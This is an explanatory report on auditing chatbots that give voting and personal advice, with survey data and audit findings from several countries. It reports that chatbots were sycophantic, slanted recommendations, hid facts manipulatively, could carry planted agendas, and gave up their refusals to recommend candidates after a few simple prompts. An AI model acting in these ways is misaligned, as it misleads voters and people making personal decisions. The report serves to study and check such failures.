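# Independent audits and second-opinion systems as checks on AI advisers

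## What are AI advisers, and what would a check on them have to catch?

An AI adviser is an AI assistant that someone consults before forming a political view or making a personal decision. The best-known assistants are chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and SpaceX's Grok. Each runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever a user types. Their makers built them as general-purpose tools, so someone can use the same chatbot to plan the week's meals and to ask about a political candidate, a rash or a failing marriage.

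NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes how Adam Johnson, a 40-year-old graphic designer in West Virginia, used ChatGPT to go through his midterm ballot in September 2026. He spent hours telling it which issues mattered to him and asking how the candidates compared. In one reply, ChatGPT said it should not try to manipulate his political views or tell him how to vote. Johnson had no way to test that assurance, because he saw only one conversation, about questions he had not yet settled.

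Two kinds of check could help people in his position. An independent audit is a systematic test of an AI adviser, or of the company behind it, by a body the company does not control, which publishes its conclusions. A second-opinion system is another AI that answers the same question, argues against the first adviser, or monitors its replies for the user. How useful either can be depends on who takes advice from chatbots and what can go wrong with that advice.

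### How many people ask

About half of American adults (49%) have used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024, according to Pew figures reported by ABC News (Guskin and Schreier, 2026, *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*). In June, Pew Research Center (2026) found that about a quarter of adults use chatbots daily and one in ten turn to them for emotional support. Many more use them for health: 34% do so for at least one of eight health or medical reasons, Pew Research Center (2026) found in August. In Britain, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,499 eligible voters just after the July 2024 general election for *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*. Of those who used chatbots, 18.3% had asked about personal issues such as health and relationships, and 10.8% had asked for legal or financial advice.

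Estimates of how many Americans use AI for elections range from 8% to 40%. The lowest comes from Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026), which found in mid-October that 8% of 5,273 adults said they were using chatbots to find information about that year's elections. The highest comes from a survey that the National Conference on Citizenship (NCoC) ran with researchers from the Carter Center. According to Lebanon24's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صناديق الاقتراع الأميركية.. 36% استشاروه بشأن المرشحين*, the share of Americans who had used AI for at least one election task rose from 28% to 40% in two weeks. Between these, Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* cites recent surveys at 10 to 15%. The polling firm Change Research found in May that 15% of registered voters planned to seek political information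 from chatbots, according to caucusai's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*. The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants put AI use connected with politics, elections and voting at 20%, according to Mediafax's *Alegătorii din SUA apelează tot mai des la inteligența artificială*.

Much of the gap probably comes from what the pollsters counted. Pew asked a single question about looking for election information. A count of anyone who has done at least one election task also includes people who once asked an AI where their polling station was, and who may not think of that as using AI for the election. The NCoC survey's figure fell from 40% to 25% when it counted only research on candidates. The British survey shows the same effect within one sample. When Luettgau and colleagues asked voters where they had got political information over the previous four weeks,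 9% named chatbots, but when they asked chatbot users what they used the tools for, those who had looked into politics or current affairs made up 13% of all eligible voters.

Samples and timing matter too. Change Research recruited through online adverts and text messages, which tends to reach people who are already at ease with such tools, and it asked about plans. Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية* reports that Yale researchers had about 2,500 people question chatbots in the weeks before the midterms, and that 36% of them asked for help in choosing a candidate. Everyone in that study already used a chatbot at least weekly, so the 36% does not represent the electorate. The twelve-point rise in the NCoC survey over a fortnight may reflect the approach of polling day, or noise. Lebanon24 gives neither the sample size nor the wording of the questions, so the 40% is the least well documented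 of these figures. Pew's 8% is the safer guide to deliberate election research.

Fewer still want to know whom to vote for. In the Pew survey, 40% of those who used chatbots for the election sought suggestions about their vote, or roughly 3% of adults. Before the British local elections of May 2026, nearly 5% of voters had already used a chatbot to decide their vote and one in seven were open to doing so (Erikson 2026, *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly*). In a Dutch survey of 1,220 people by de León, Votta and colleagues, one in ten said they were likely to ask an AI for political advice, as did 17.2% of those under 35.

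People who ask chatbots for voting recommendations usually get them. For *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), NPR journalists asked five chatbots for such recommendations. All five declined at first, but after two or three prompts, including a plea that the user was in a hurry, every chatbot except Gemini produced a list of candidates. In the Yale study, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations once users had shared their political positions, and Claude did so in 40%.

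### Five faults

A voter might ask an AI adviser, "I care most about the cost of living. Which candidate for governor should I choose, and how do I register?" Someone else might ask, "My partner and I fight about money every week. Should I leave?" The advice on either question can go wrong in five ways, and each kind of error calls for a different test.

The most obvious kind of failure is factual error. When NPR reviewed Claude's answer to a question about voting in Michigan's 4th congressional district, the registration deadlines in it were later than the real ones, so a voter who trusted them could have missed the chance to register. An adviser might wrongly tell the person in the unhappy relationship that moving out ends their liability for a joint loan. Errors like these can do serious harm, but a checker can compare them with a public record or a statute.

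Slant is a systematic tilt of answers towards one party, side or interest. It can be present even when every fact in every answer is correct, and it is often visible only across many answers. For example, an adviser might name one party's candidate more often than voters' stated priorities warrant, or lean towards recommending separation whoever is asking.

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If a voter hints that the governor has let her down, a sycophantic adviser tells her that the challenger has the stronger plan. It tells her neighbour, who likes the governor, the opposite. When one partner in a couple wants to leave and the other wants to stay, it supports both. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, described the result to NPR: "you leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world." Unlike slant, sycophancy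 pushes different users in different directions, so an auditor who only added up the recommendations could find a perfect balance between the parties and miss it. To detect it, the auditor has to ask the same question while varying the opinion that the user professes.

Persuasion means changing someone's mind by any means, including reasons they can examine. Manipulation is influence that hides its aim or exploits weaknesses in a person's judgement instead of offering such reasons. An adviser manipulates the voter if it leaves out a candidate's record on energy bills because that record would put her off. Under OpenAI's election policy, as NPR quotes it, ChatGPT should not "conceal relevant facts or viewpoints to nudge them in a particular direction." In the relationship case, an adviser might play on the user's fear of being alone to keep the conversation going. The wording alone reveals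 little here, because "You may be lonely for a while" can be pressure or an honest warning, depending on why the adviser says it and the context.

The last fault is a planted agenda, an aim that an owner, an advertiser or an outsider has put into the advice without the user's knowledge. Erikson writes that an owner could decide to promote certain parties, advertisers could pay for a place in the answers, and a foreign government could poison the data from which a model learns. OpenAI is already testing adverts in ChatGPT. Outsiders also have a cheaper method that needs no access to the company. Campaigns now write web pages for chatbots to pick up and repeat, a practice called generative engine optimisation. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center warned in NPR that an answer about a candidate may reflect who worked hardest to get into it. The unhappy partner might meet the commercial version,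 a recommendation for a counselling app that paid for the mention. A planted agenda differs from the other faults in its origin, but in the text it can look like an error, a slant or a manipulative omission, and it may not show at all until somebody asks about the candidate it concerns.

### How much influence advisers have

These faults matter largely because chatbots can change people's minds. The best evidence for this is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford. It compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations in all. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it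 again. The researchers compared the change in rating, called belief shift, with the shift among people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political. The AI systems moved people 8.2 points more than ordinary members of the public, 5.9 points more than professional canvassers and 4.6 points more than elite debaters. The debaters, some of them world champions, had researched the issues in advance and could win up to £1,000.

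The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Across conditions, the number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted its effect, and did so better than the number of accurate claims. Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share they had read was almost unrelated to their sense that the other side had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

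In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with a canvasser who had fundraised professionally raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and a conversation with the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect on donations. The researchers had also instructed the AI to persuade, which ordinary users don't do when they ask for advice. The experiments therefore show what these systems can do, but are weaker evidence of what happens in a typical conversation. It is still unclear whether small effects add up for someone who consults a chatbot every day.

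There is also good evidence of benefit. Luettgau and colleagues followed their survey with randomised trials on 2,858 people. In the main trial, participants researched two of four contested topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy), some with a chatbot and some with a search engine, and rated true and false statements before and after. Both groups came to believe more of the true statements and fewer of the false ones, to about the same extent, and the chatbot users finished slightly sooner. This does not prove that the two methods are equal, because the interval around the difference between them (−0.09 to 0.13) is wider than the ±0.05 band the researchers had defined in advance as negligible, and the gain from doing any research was only 0.26 on the same scale. Still, nothing in the trial suggests that researching politics with a chatbot left people worse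 informed.

A trial by Luettgau and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the Oxford results. They instructed GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to be sycophantic or persuasive, and found no difference from its normal behaviour. The results may differ because Luettgau and colleagues measured belief in factual statements, while Hackenburg and colleagues measured support for policies. A person can learn true things from an advocate and still end up on the advocate's side. The persuasive version also argued for a side chosen at random, so averaging over all participants could have hidden shifts in opposite directions.

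Any check should therefore preserve the benefits of AI advisers. Voter guides improve participation, but, as Stanford Impact Labs points out, people with little political knowledge are the least likely to use them. A chatbot will answer these people's questions at any hour and at their own level. Erikson objects on these grounds to the outright ban on chatbot voting advice that Brazil's electoral court imposed in March 2026.

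### Why one reader misses a slant

Before the October 2025 election in the Netherlands, the Dutch data protection authority compared several chatbots with established voting guides. According to de León and colleagues, the chatbots named one of two parties, the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA, as the best match in more than 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in over 80%. Some other parties hardly ever appeared, even when a voter's positions matched theirs perfectly. The PVV is on the far right and GroenLinks-PvdA is on the left, so the tilt was away from the centre, and a test only for left-wing or right-wing bias might have missed it. A voter who was told "PVV" would have seen no sign of this tilt, because the reply gave reasons, the party does hold strong views on immigration, and it is the right answer for some voters.

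A single answer can reveal little about whether an adviser is biased. Suppose two candidates suit a voter equally well, and a biased adviser names the first 60% of the time, where a fair one would name her 50% of the time. One answer in her favour is only 1.2 times as likely to come from the biased adviser as from the fair one, so it is very weak evidence of bias. An investigator would need about 200 independent answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the bias at the usual 5% significance level, far more than anyone would collect when deciding how to vote or whether to leave a partner.

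General wariness is a poor substitute for a check, because a reader who distrusts every answer equally still does not know which one to discount, or in which direction. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) reports that only 20% of Americans find it easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate, and in the NCoC survey about 22% had much confidence that AI would be neutral about candidates. Among British voters who had used chatbots for politics, 62% thought them neutral, and those who saw a bias were fairly evenly split on whether it leaned left or right.

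### What each check can see

Auditors can collect the 200 answers and look for patterns that no single user could notice. They can also ask the voter's question on behalf of invented people who differ in one respect at a time, or ask the relationship question from each partner's side, and compare the replies. Thousands of replies are too many to read, so auditors may use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers and may have faults of its own. The findings help everyone, including people who never thought to doubt their adviser. Erikson concedes that most voters would not read an audit, but expects the press to report the results, as it did with the Dutch warning, and companies to respond to the publicity.

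What an audit can find depends on the auditor's access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send questions and read answers. Inside access adds the model's internals, its training data and instructions, or the company's records and staff. Without it, an auditor may not be able to find a well-hidden agenda. Many tests also run through an API, the programmers' route to a model, which may lack the instructions, memory and safeguards of the consumer app. Anthropic made this complaint about a study of election answers that NPR covered; the non-profit behind the study replied that its own comparison had found similar results through the API and the website. Personalisation, which adapts answers to what the system remembers or infers about the user, also limits audits, because someone with a long-used account may get advice that no auditor's new account would. An audit can disclose these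 limits by stating an assurance level, a grade for how much confidence its conclusions deserve given what the auditor could see and verify.

A second-opinion system works on one conversation, including everything the user disclosed in it, and can step in before the user acts. The simplest version puts the same question to another chatbot. A more elaborate version is debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers and a judge, here the user, decides between them. Researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, to find out what the opponent adds. A monitor flags replies that look misleading or manipulative, without answering the question itself.

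All of these depend on the second AI making different mistakes from the first. But different models tend to get the same questions wrong, a problem called correlated errors, and they often draw on the same web pages. In the election study that NPR covered, every chatbot platform commonly cited betting markets when a voter asked who was winning. A user who checked one chatbot against another would have seen the same kind of source each time. A page that a campaign had written for chatbots to find would also show up in each one's answers.

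The two checks therefore suit different faults. A second adviser with access to the official deadlines can correct the voter's registration date immediately, months before an audit could appear. It can also tell the unhappy partner how the quarrel might look from the other side, which is useful when an adviser hears from only one of the two people. But it cannot show that the first adviser sides with the asker in nine cases out of ten, because it sees only this case. Showing that requires an audit that runs the question many times. The audit can also show which chatbots make different enough mistakes to be useful as second advisers.

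## How do outsiders audit political advice, and what have they found?

A black-box audit requires no cooperation from the company behind a chatbot. Shortly before Hungary's 2026 parliamentary election, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties), a campaign group based in Berlin, ran a small such audit of ChatGPT and Gemini. Its preliminary report, *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026), gives the wording of the prompts and the counts, so it is a useful guide to the method.

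### From question to score

The auditor first chooses questions, then invents voters to answer them. Liberties took its questions from Voksmonitor, a Hungarian voting-advice application (a website that asks people for their views on policy and shows them which parties agree). It then created five voters, each holding exactly the positions of one of the five parties with a national list. The researchers pasted each voter's views into the two chatbots and asked either whom to vote for or what percentage of the views matched each party.

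They sent each request ten times because a chatbot's wording is partly random, and the same prompt can produce quite different advice. Each request used a clean browser session, to remove any personalisation, with the language set to Hungarian and the location to Hungary. Five voters, two chatbots, two kinds of request and ten repetitions produced 200 answers. For the voter with the views of Fidesz, then the governing party, ChatGPT gave a 25–35% match with another party, MSZP, in one run and a 60–70% match in another run of the same prompt.

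By testing more fictional voters, auditors can find out what drives the advice. *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, published in the newsletter freesystems, describes an audit of chatbots' advice on Japan's 2026 snap election by Sho Miyazaki and the Stanford academic who writes the newsletter. They created 36,300 voters who varied in gender, region and political views. The advice depended mostly on those views. Changing a voter's stance on one issue moved the chatbots' party recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while changing gender or region moved them by only 0.5 to 7.

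Some auditors use mirrored prompts instead of voters. These are pairs of requests that differ only in the political side they concern. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity and then to criticise Islam. It wrote a long critique of Christianity under ten headings, from abuse cover-ups to political authoritarianism. For Islam, it declined to make "a blanket attack", offered a few criticisms of particular laws and movements, and added that most Muslims are ordinary people. Someone who saw only one of the replies might find it reasonable.

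The auditor then has to score the answers. At Liberties, two researchers coded every answer separately and the research lead reviewed their disagreements. Coding takes judgement because many answers began by refusing to say how to vote, then steered the user towards certain parties anyway. An auditor who only counted refusals would conclude that the chatbots rarely gave voting advice, even though the full answers suggest that they usually did.

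### What counts as the right answer

An auditor can find a fault from counts only if they know what a good adviser would have answered. Most of the European audits take this benchmark from voting-advice tools, whose makers compile party positions on a standard list of questions. If an invented voter agrees with one party on everything, the right answer is clearly that party, and anyone can check it.

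But this benchmark assumes that people should vote for whichever party agrees with them most often. A real voter may care about one issue above all others, or may not want to waste a vote on a party too small to enter parliament. Liberties criticises both chatbots for ignoring such considerations, yet a chatbot that acted on them would score worse on Liberties' own test. Voters who agree with a party on every point are also easier to advise than real people, who hold a mixture of views. A chatbot's failure with them is a bad sign, but success would prove little about how it advises anyone else.

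Many answers can't be checked against a table of party positions. Whether an answer about immigration is fair, complete and well sourced is a matter of opinion, so auditors may ask specialists to rate it. This method assumes that the specialists agree with each other and don't share a political slant. It is also slow, so many auditors use LLM judges instead.

The auditor gives the judge each answer and a list of scoring rules, and asks for a score. The judge can apply the same rules to any number of answers, but the auditor has to assume that it applies them equally to left and right, even though the audit is testing whether other models treat the two sides equally. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that judges differ in how much asymmetry they count as bias. The ranking of the tested models stayed the same when the researchers repeated the scoring with other leading models as judges. This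 supports their comparisons between models well, but it supports any single score less, because judges that all leaned the same way would also give similar results.

### Matching voters to parties

The Dutch data protection authority, which also coordinates AI supervision in the Netherlands, has audited chatbots before two elections. The first study tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and the French Mistral (Al Jazeera, *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns*, 2025), using the voting tools Kieskompas and StemWijzer as a benchmark (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *AP warns*, 2025). In that study, the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA came first more than half the time.

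The 56% figure could mislead on its own, because it depends on which voters the auditors invented. If most of them had held the views of those two parties, 56% might even have been too low. The stronger evidence is that the chatbots rarely recommended the BBB, CDA, SGP or DENK, even to voters who matched them exactly. According to TRT World's *AI chatbots ‘unreliable and biased’ in election guidance, says Dutch watchdog*, the authority attributed the failures to the way chatbots work. It did not accuse anyone of rigging them.

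The authority repeated the exercise before the municipal elections of March 2026, this time including Claude. Security.NL's *AP adviseert opnieuw om AI-chatbots niet te gebruiken voor stemadvies* reported that the chatbots withheld advice in only 7% of requests. When they named a first choice, it was a local party in 1% of cases, although local parties had won 36% of the vote at the previous elections, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Chatbots die stemadvies geven, negeren lokale partijen, klaagt AP*.

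Past vote share is a less exact benchmark than a match on policy. People may choose a local party because they know one of its councillors, and a chatbot could not learn that from a list of their policy views. A fair adviser might therefore recommend local parties less than 36% of the time, but this can hardly explain a figure as low as 1%. The chatbots could also name very few local parties. The authority suggested that the models had seen little about these parties in training, and that the available information is often sparse or out of date.

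In Hungary, the errors hurt Tisza, the main challenger to Fidesz. Liberties found that Gemini named Fidesz as the best match for the Fidesz voter in all ten runs, but named Tisza for the Tisza voter in only one. ChatGPT matched the Fidesz voter correctly in five of ten runs and the Tisza voter in none. Half of its answers to the Tisza voter named the Democratic Coalition, a small party with little chance of reaching the 5% needed to enter parliament. When researchers asked for percentages, ChatGPT gave scores to several parties that were not standing but never to Tisza.

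With only ten runs, a chatbot that never names a party could still have a true rate of naming it as high as 26%. But if Gemini had been equally good at recognising both parties, a gap as wide as one answer in ten versus ten in ten would arise by chance only about once in 8,000 attempts. The cause is less clear, but all of ChatGPT's answers to the Tisza voter discussed parties that were not running, which suggests outdated information about Hungarian politics more than a preference for Fidesz. It also directed these voters to other opposition parties rather than the government.

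*What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?*, by Simon, reports that the fuller study covered all five parties and that both chatbots again often failed to pick the right one. Tisza later won a two-thirds majority, and Liberties does not claim that the chatbots affected the result. In a closer election, it would have taken fewer such errors to change the outcome.

In February and March 2026, a Danish team led by Stephanie Brandl of the University of Copenhagen ran two tests on models from the ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families, without giving them any background information. In the first, the models answered a newspaper's candidate quiz themselves. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* reports that all of them landed at the centre or to its left, near the Social Democrats and The Alternative, a green party. In the second, the team created simulated voters from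 real candidates' quiz answers and asked the chatbots to recommend a party to each.

The models too often recommended the Red–Green Alliance (left), the Moderates (centre) and Liberal Alliance (free-market right). Some models never put the Conservatives, the Denmark Democrats or Venstre, a large centre-right party, first for anyone. A model's own answers to a political quiz were therefore a poor guide to the advice it gave voters. An auditor who ran only the quiz would have reported a mild lean to the left and missed that the models recommended Liberal Alliance too often.

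In Japan, every model tested recommended the Communist Party to left-leaning voters, although the party holds about 0.9% of lower house seats and several other parties took similar positions on the issues in the test. freesystems suggests this happened because the Communist Party's daily newspaper is free to read online, while big national newspapers block the programs that collect text for AI companies. The party's site was among the sources the models cited most, and when the researchers asked the models to classify web pages, they often misclassified it as independent journalism. The audit does not prove that this caused the recommendations, since nobody reran the test without the party's site.

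The chatbots in these audits concentrated their recommendations on a few parties, which differed from country to country. Sparse or uneven information about the parties explains this pattern better than a single political leaning does. Auditors therefore cannot assume that a chatbot that showed no bias in one country will show none in another.

### Bias that shows only in pairs

American audits more often examine how chatbots discuss politics than whom they recommend. Phan and colleagues, most of whom work at the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, set out to measure what they call covert political bias. A model shows this bias when it takes no open position but treats matching topics from left and right differently, for example by adding caveats to only one side's case or demanding stronger proof from that side. Even word order can create bias, since "While his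 speech was received well, it included several controversial claims" leaves a worse impression of the speaker than the same two facts in reverse.

The researchers assembled 50 pairs of topics with similar roles on opposite political sides, such as socialism and capitalism, Obama and Reagan, and gun control and Second Amendment rights. They asked each model to argue for and against each topic, and an LLM judge gave two kinds of score.

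For the first measure, Sentiment Consistency, the judge reads both answers in a pair together. It looks for 38 techniques in seven categories, including cherry-picked facts and unrepresentative examples, and decides whether the pair shows no, slight or frequent bias. For the second, Helpfulness Consistency, it reads each answer alone and rates it unhelpful, partly helpful or helpful. The researchers average each kind of score into a percentage, where higher is better.

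They need both measures because a model could score well on either one without giving good answers. A model that hedged every answer would look balanced but help nobody, while one that fully complied with every request would be helpful but would produce propaganda for each side. The scores for several commercial models, and for a small open model that the researchers trained, were as follows.

| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
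|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |

Neither score shows which side a model favours. Despite its name, the second doesn't compare the sides, because it averages scores for single answers. A model that helped with every left-wing request and refused every right-wing one would score about the same as a model that gave partial help to both. A separate Anthropic benchmark, called Even-handedness, compares the sides by checking whether a model helps both or declines both. Grok 4.3 scored 53% on it, compared with 71.5% for helpfulness, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored 91% and 90%.

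The training used about 1,000 prompts, half for balance and half for helpfulness. For each topic in the balance half, the researchers generated one answer slanted to the left and one slanted to the right. Qwen3-14B then wrote its own answer, and a judge placed it on a scale from 1 (like the left-slanted one) to 5 (like the right-slanted one). An answer in the middle earned the most reward. The researchers multiplied this reward by a helpfulness reward, so a useless answer earned nothing however balanced it was, and a noncommittal one earned little. Over many rounds, the training made highly rewarded kinds of answer more likely.

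The trained model beat every commercial model in the comparison on both scores. To avoid inflating its results, the researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge in training and GPT-5.5 as the judge in testing. But both judges worked from the same list of techniques, so the model had in effect been trained on the test's criteria. Its rise from 82% to 98% on Anthropic's benchmark is better evidence, because that benchmark uses quite different prompts. The training also had effects that it didn't directly reward. In a test of how a model trades off the lives of different groups, Qwen3-14B had valued every non-white group well below white people before training, and afterwards the values were much closer to equal. Its policy preferences also became somewhat more centrist.

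Instructions alone helped less. When the researchers gave Claude models Anthropic's published instructions for even-handedness, balance improved but helpfulness fell by about the same amount.

A score of 61.5% after training still leaves plenty of asymmetry. The topics are mostly American or Western, and each test is a single message, whereas a real user may reveal a political opinion gradually over a long conversation. The definition of balance also depends on the two slanted answers, which an AI wrote. If the right-slanted answer were milder than the left-slanted one, the midpoint between them would lie to the left, and training would steer the model toward it. People also dispute whether the midpoint is fair in the first place.

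### Why the audits disagree

In another widely covered American audit, Forum AI, a start-up that tests chatbots, asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. According to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% contained at least one factual error, and for Grok the figure was almost 52%. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, built with advice from specialists in foreign affairs and other fields.

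The 90% failure rate is less alarming than it looks, because an answer failed if it fell short on any one of accuracy, bias or sources. If failing on accuracy meant containing a factual error, more than half of all the election answers had their facts right but failed on bias or sources, and those grades depend heavily on how strict the grader is. The error rate is more reliable, and so is the count of citations, since anyone can look up who owns a website. Of the answers on foreign policy, 35% cited state-controlled media such as Russia's RT or China's Global Times.

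The Washington Post tested six models with short questions on contested issues. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* reports that OpenAI's model gave one-sided left-leaning answers 80% of the time, while Gemini presented both sides more than 90% of the time. Grok leaned right more often than the others, but still gave left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones. Arya, a chatbot that the social network Gab markets to conservative Christians, also gave left-leaning arguments in many of its answers.

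Forum AI found that Gemini leaned left, while the Post found it mostly even-handed. These findings could both be true, because Forum AI reported the direction of an answer only when its grader had already judged that answer biased. A chatbot that gave balanced answers nine times out of ten and leaned left in the tenth would fit both descriptions.

Findings about Grok are less consistent. Its biased answers leaned mainly right in Forum AI's study, but its arguments leaned mainly left in the Post's. The questions differed, and a model can write a left-leaning argument about campaign finance and a right-leaning account of an election. Results also vary by version. In the tests by Phan and colleagues, Grok 4.1 Fast had the best average score of any commercial model and Grok 4.3 had the worst. A headline about "Grok" may therefore describe a version that users no longer have or never had.

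Much of the remaining disagreement comes from measuring different things. The Post looked at which arguments a model makes, the European audits at which party it recommends, and Phan and colleagues at whether it treats two sides alike. The Danish tests show that the first two measures can give different results for the same models. A model could also lean left in its arguments and still score well on paired prompts if it was equally helpful to both sides and used the same tone. The meaning of "left" also varies by country, since a centrist position in Denmark may count as left-wing in the United States.

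These problems don't make the audits useless, but they do make it a mistake to average the results into one bias score for each chatbot. The audits are most reliable when they compare models on the same questions in the same week, or when they find a failure so large that no reasonable change of benchmark would remove it, such as Tisza's absence from ChatGPT's percentages.

The companies mostly reply by describing their intentions. Anthropic told Bloomberg, whose report The Straits Times carried, that it trains Claude to give opposing views equal depth and engagement, and it asked to see Forum AI's data. The other three companies did not comment on that study. In response to the Post, Google said that it builds Gemini not to favour any ideology, and OpenAI said that ChatGPT is objective by default and that it works to measure and reduce bias. These replies do not answer the findings, because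 a company can aim for balance and fail to achieve it. Anthropic's request for the data is more useful, because others can check a grader's verdicts only if they can read the answers it graded.

OpenAI publishes its own evaluation, but Phan and colleagues point out that it scores one answer at a time, without comparing pairs. It would probably have missed GPT-5.5's cautious reply about Islam, which looks lopsided only next to the reply about Christianity. In the Netherlands, the first audit led the interior ministry to open talks with the large chatbot providers, according to Ministerie van BZK's *Beantwoording Kamervragen Bikker (ChristenUnie) over het bericht dat AI-gegenereerde stemhulpen kiezers misleiden* (2026).

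### How many answers are enough

All the failures described so far are common ones, which a few hundred answers can reveal. Rare faults need far more. Suppose a chatbot invents a scandal about a candidate in 1 of every 1,000 answers. The chance that a single answer is clean is 0.999, so the chance that *n* independent answers are all clean is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times. For a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, that product has to fall to 0.05:

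0.999ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

An auditor needs about 3,000 answers from a chatbot to have a 95% chance of catching a fault that appears in one of every 1,000 answers. As a rule of thumb, the number required is three divided by the rate of the fault. Liberties collected 100 answers from each chatbot, which would give it about a 10% chance of catching a fault this rare in any one of them. If Forum AI divided its 3,100 questions equally among four chatbots, its chance was 54%.

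The auditor needs many more answers if the fault affects only some users. Suppose the chatbot invents the scandal only for people who mention that they are first-time voters in a rural district, and only in 1 out of 1,000 answers to them. If these people make up 2% of the auditor's invented voters, the rate across the whole audit is 1 in 50,000, and the auditor needs about 150,000 answers. The 36,300 voters in the Japanese study, each put once to a single chatbot, would have about an even chance of exposing the fault.

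These figures also assume that the answers are independent and that the scorer never misses a fault. Asking one question 3,000 times will not reveal a false claim about a candidate the question never mentions, so the auditor has to ask about many topics. An LLM judge that missed one fault in five would raise the number of answers needed from 3,000 to 3,750. False alarms are a bigger problem. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of sound answers, an audit of 3,000 answers would produce about 30 false alarms and about three real faults, and a person would have to read them all. An audit of 150,000 answers for a rarer fault would still find about three real faults, but with about 1,500 false alarms.

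The solution that takes the fewest answers is to guess which voters to simulate. If the auditor suspected that the fault affected rural first-time voters and simulated only them, 3,000 answers would again be enough. A rougher guess would still help. If a fifth of the simulated voters belonged to the affected group, the auditor would need 15,000 answers. Past audits can suggest where a model lacks knowledge, since chatbots did badly with local parties in the Netherlands and with Tisza in Hungary, but they wouldn't help an auditor guess which narrow group someone had deliberately targeted.

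## Do audits measure the advice that people actually receive?

Even an audit that collects 150,000 answers measures only the system that produced them. In many large audits, researchers send questions through an API over a few days, posing as invented users who have no history with the chatbot. A real voter often opens the app weeks after the audit has ended, and the app may draw on months of her past conversations. How far the audit applies to her depends on how much each of these differences changes the advice.

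### The API and the app

In October 2026, Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races for Congress and governor. The studio told them to name one person and not to "hedge, waffle, or list both sides", according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). Through the API, Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97%. GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

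IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that the consumer apps declined to answer the same question. OpenAI said the study therefore didn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Parikh replied that simple prompts got past the refusals, and that the apps' choices then largely matched the earlier results. His reply is plausible, since NPR's journalists got past most chatbots' refusals in much the same way.

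A forced choice can turn a slight preference into the same answer every time, so 97% shows how consistently GPT leaned, but not how strongly. The prompt also left out the voter's views, which determined most of the advice in the Japanese audit. Convovo's figures best describe the advice given to someone who shares no opinions and insists on a name. When the Yale researchers let people chat freely, Grok was the only model that recommended candidates with any regularity to users who had shared no opinions, and it did so in 14% of those conversations, according to Asharq Al-Awsat.

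The models' searches may matter more to ordinary users. GPT more often looked up health care and abortion, while Grok looked up immigration, taxes, crime and energy. GPT sometimes searched for the Democrat but not the Republican. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39% of Grok's answers. Parikh argues that these search patterns will also affect answers to general questions about issues and candidates. If he is right, a chatbot's refusal to endorse anyone gives users little protection, because the slant enters during the search, before the chatbot decides whether to recommend a candidate.

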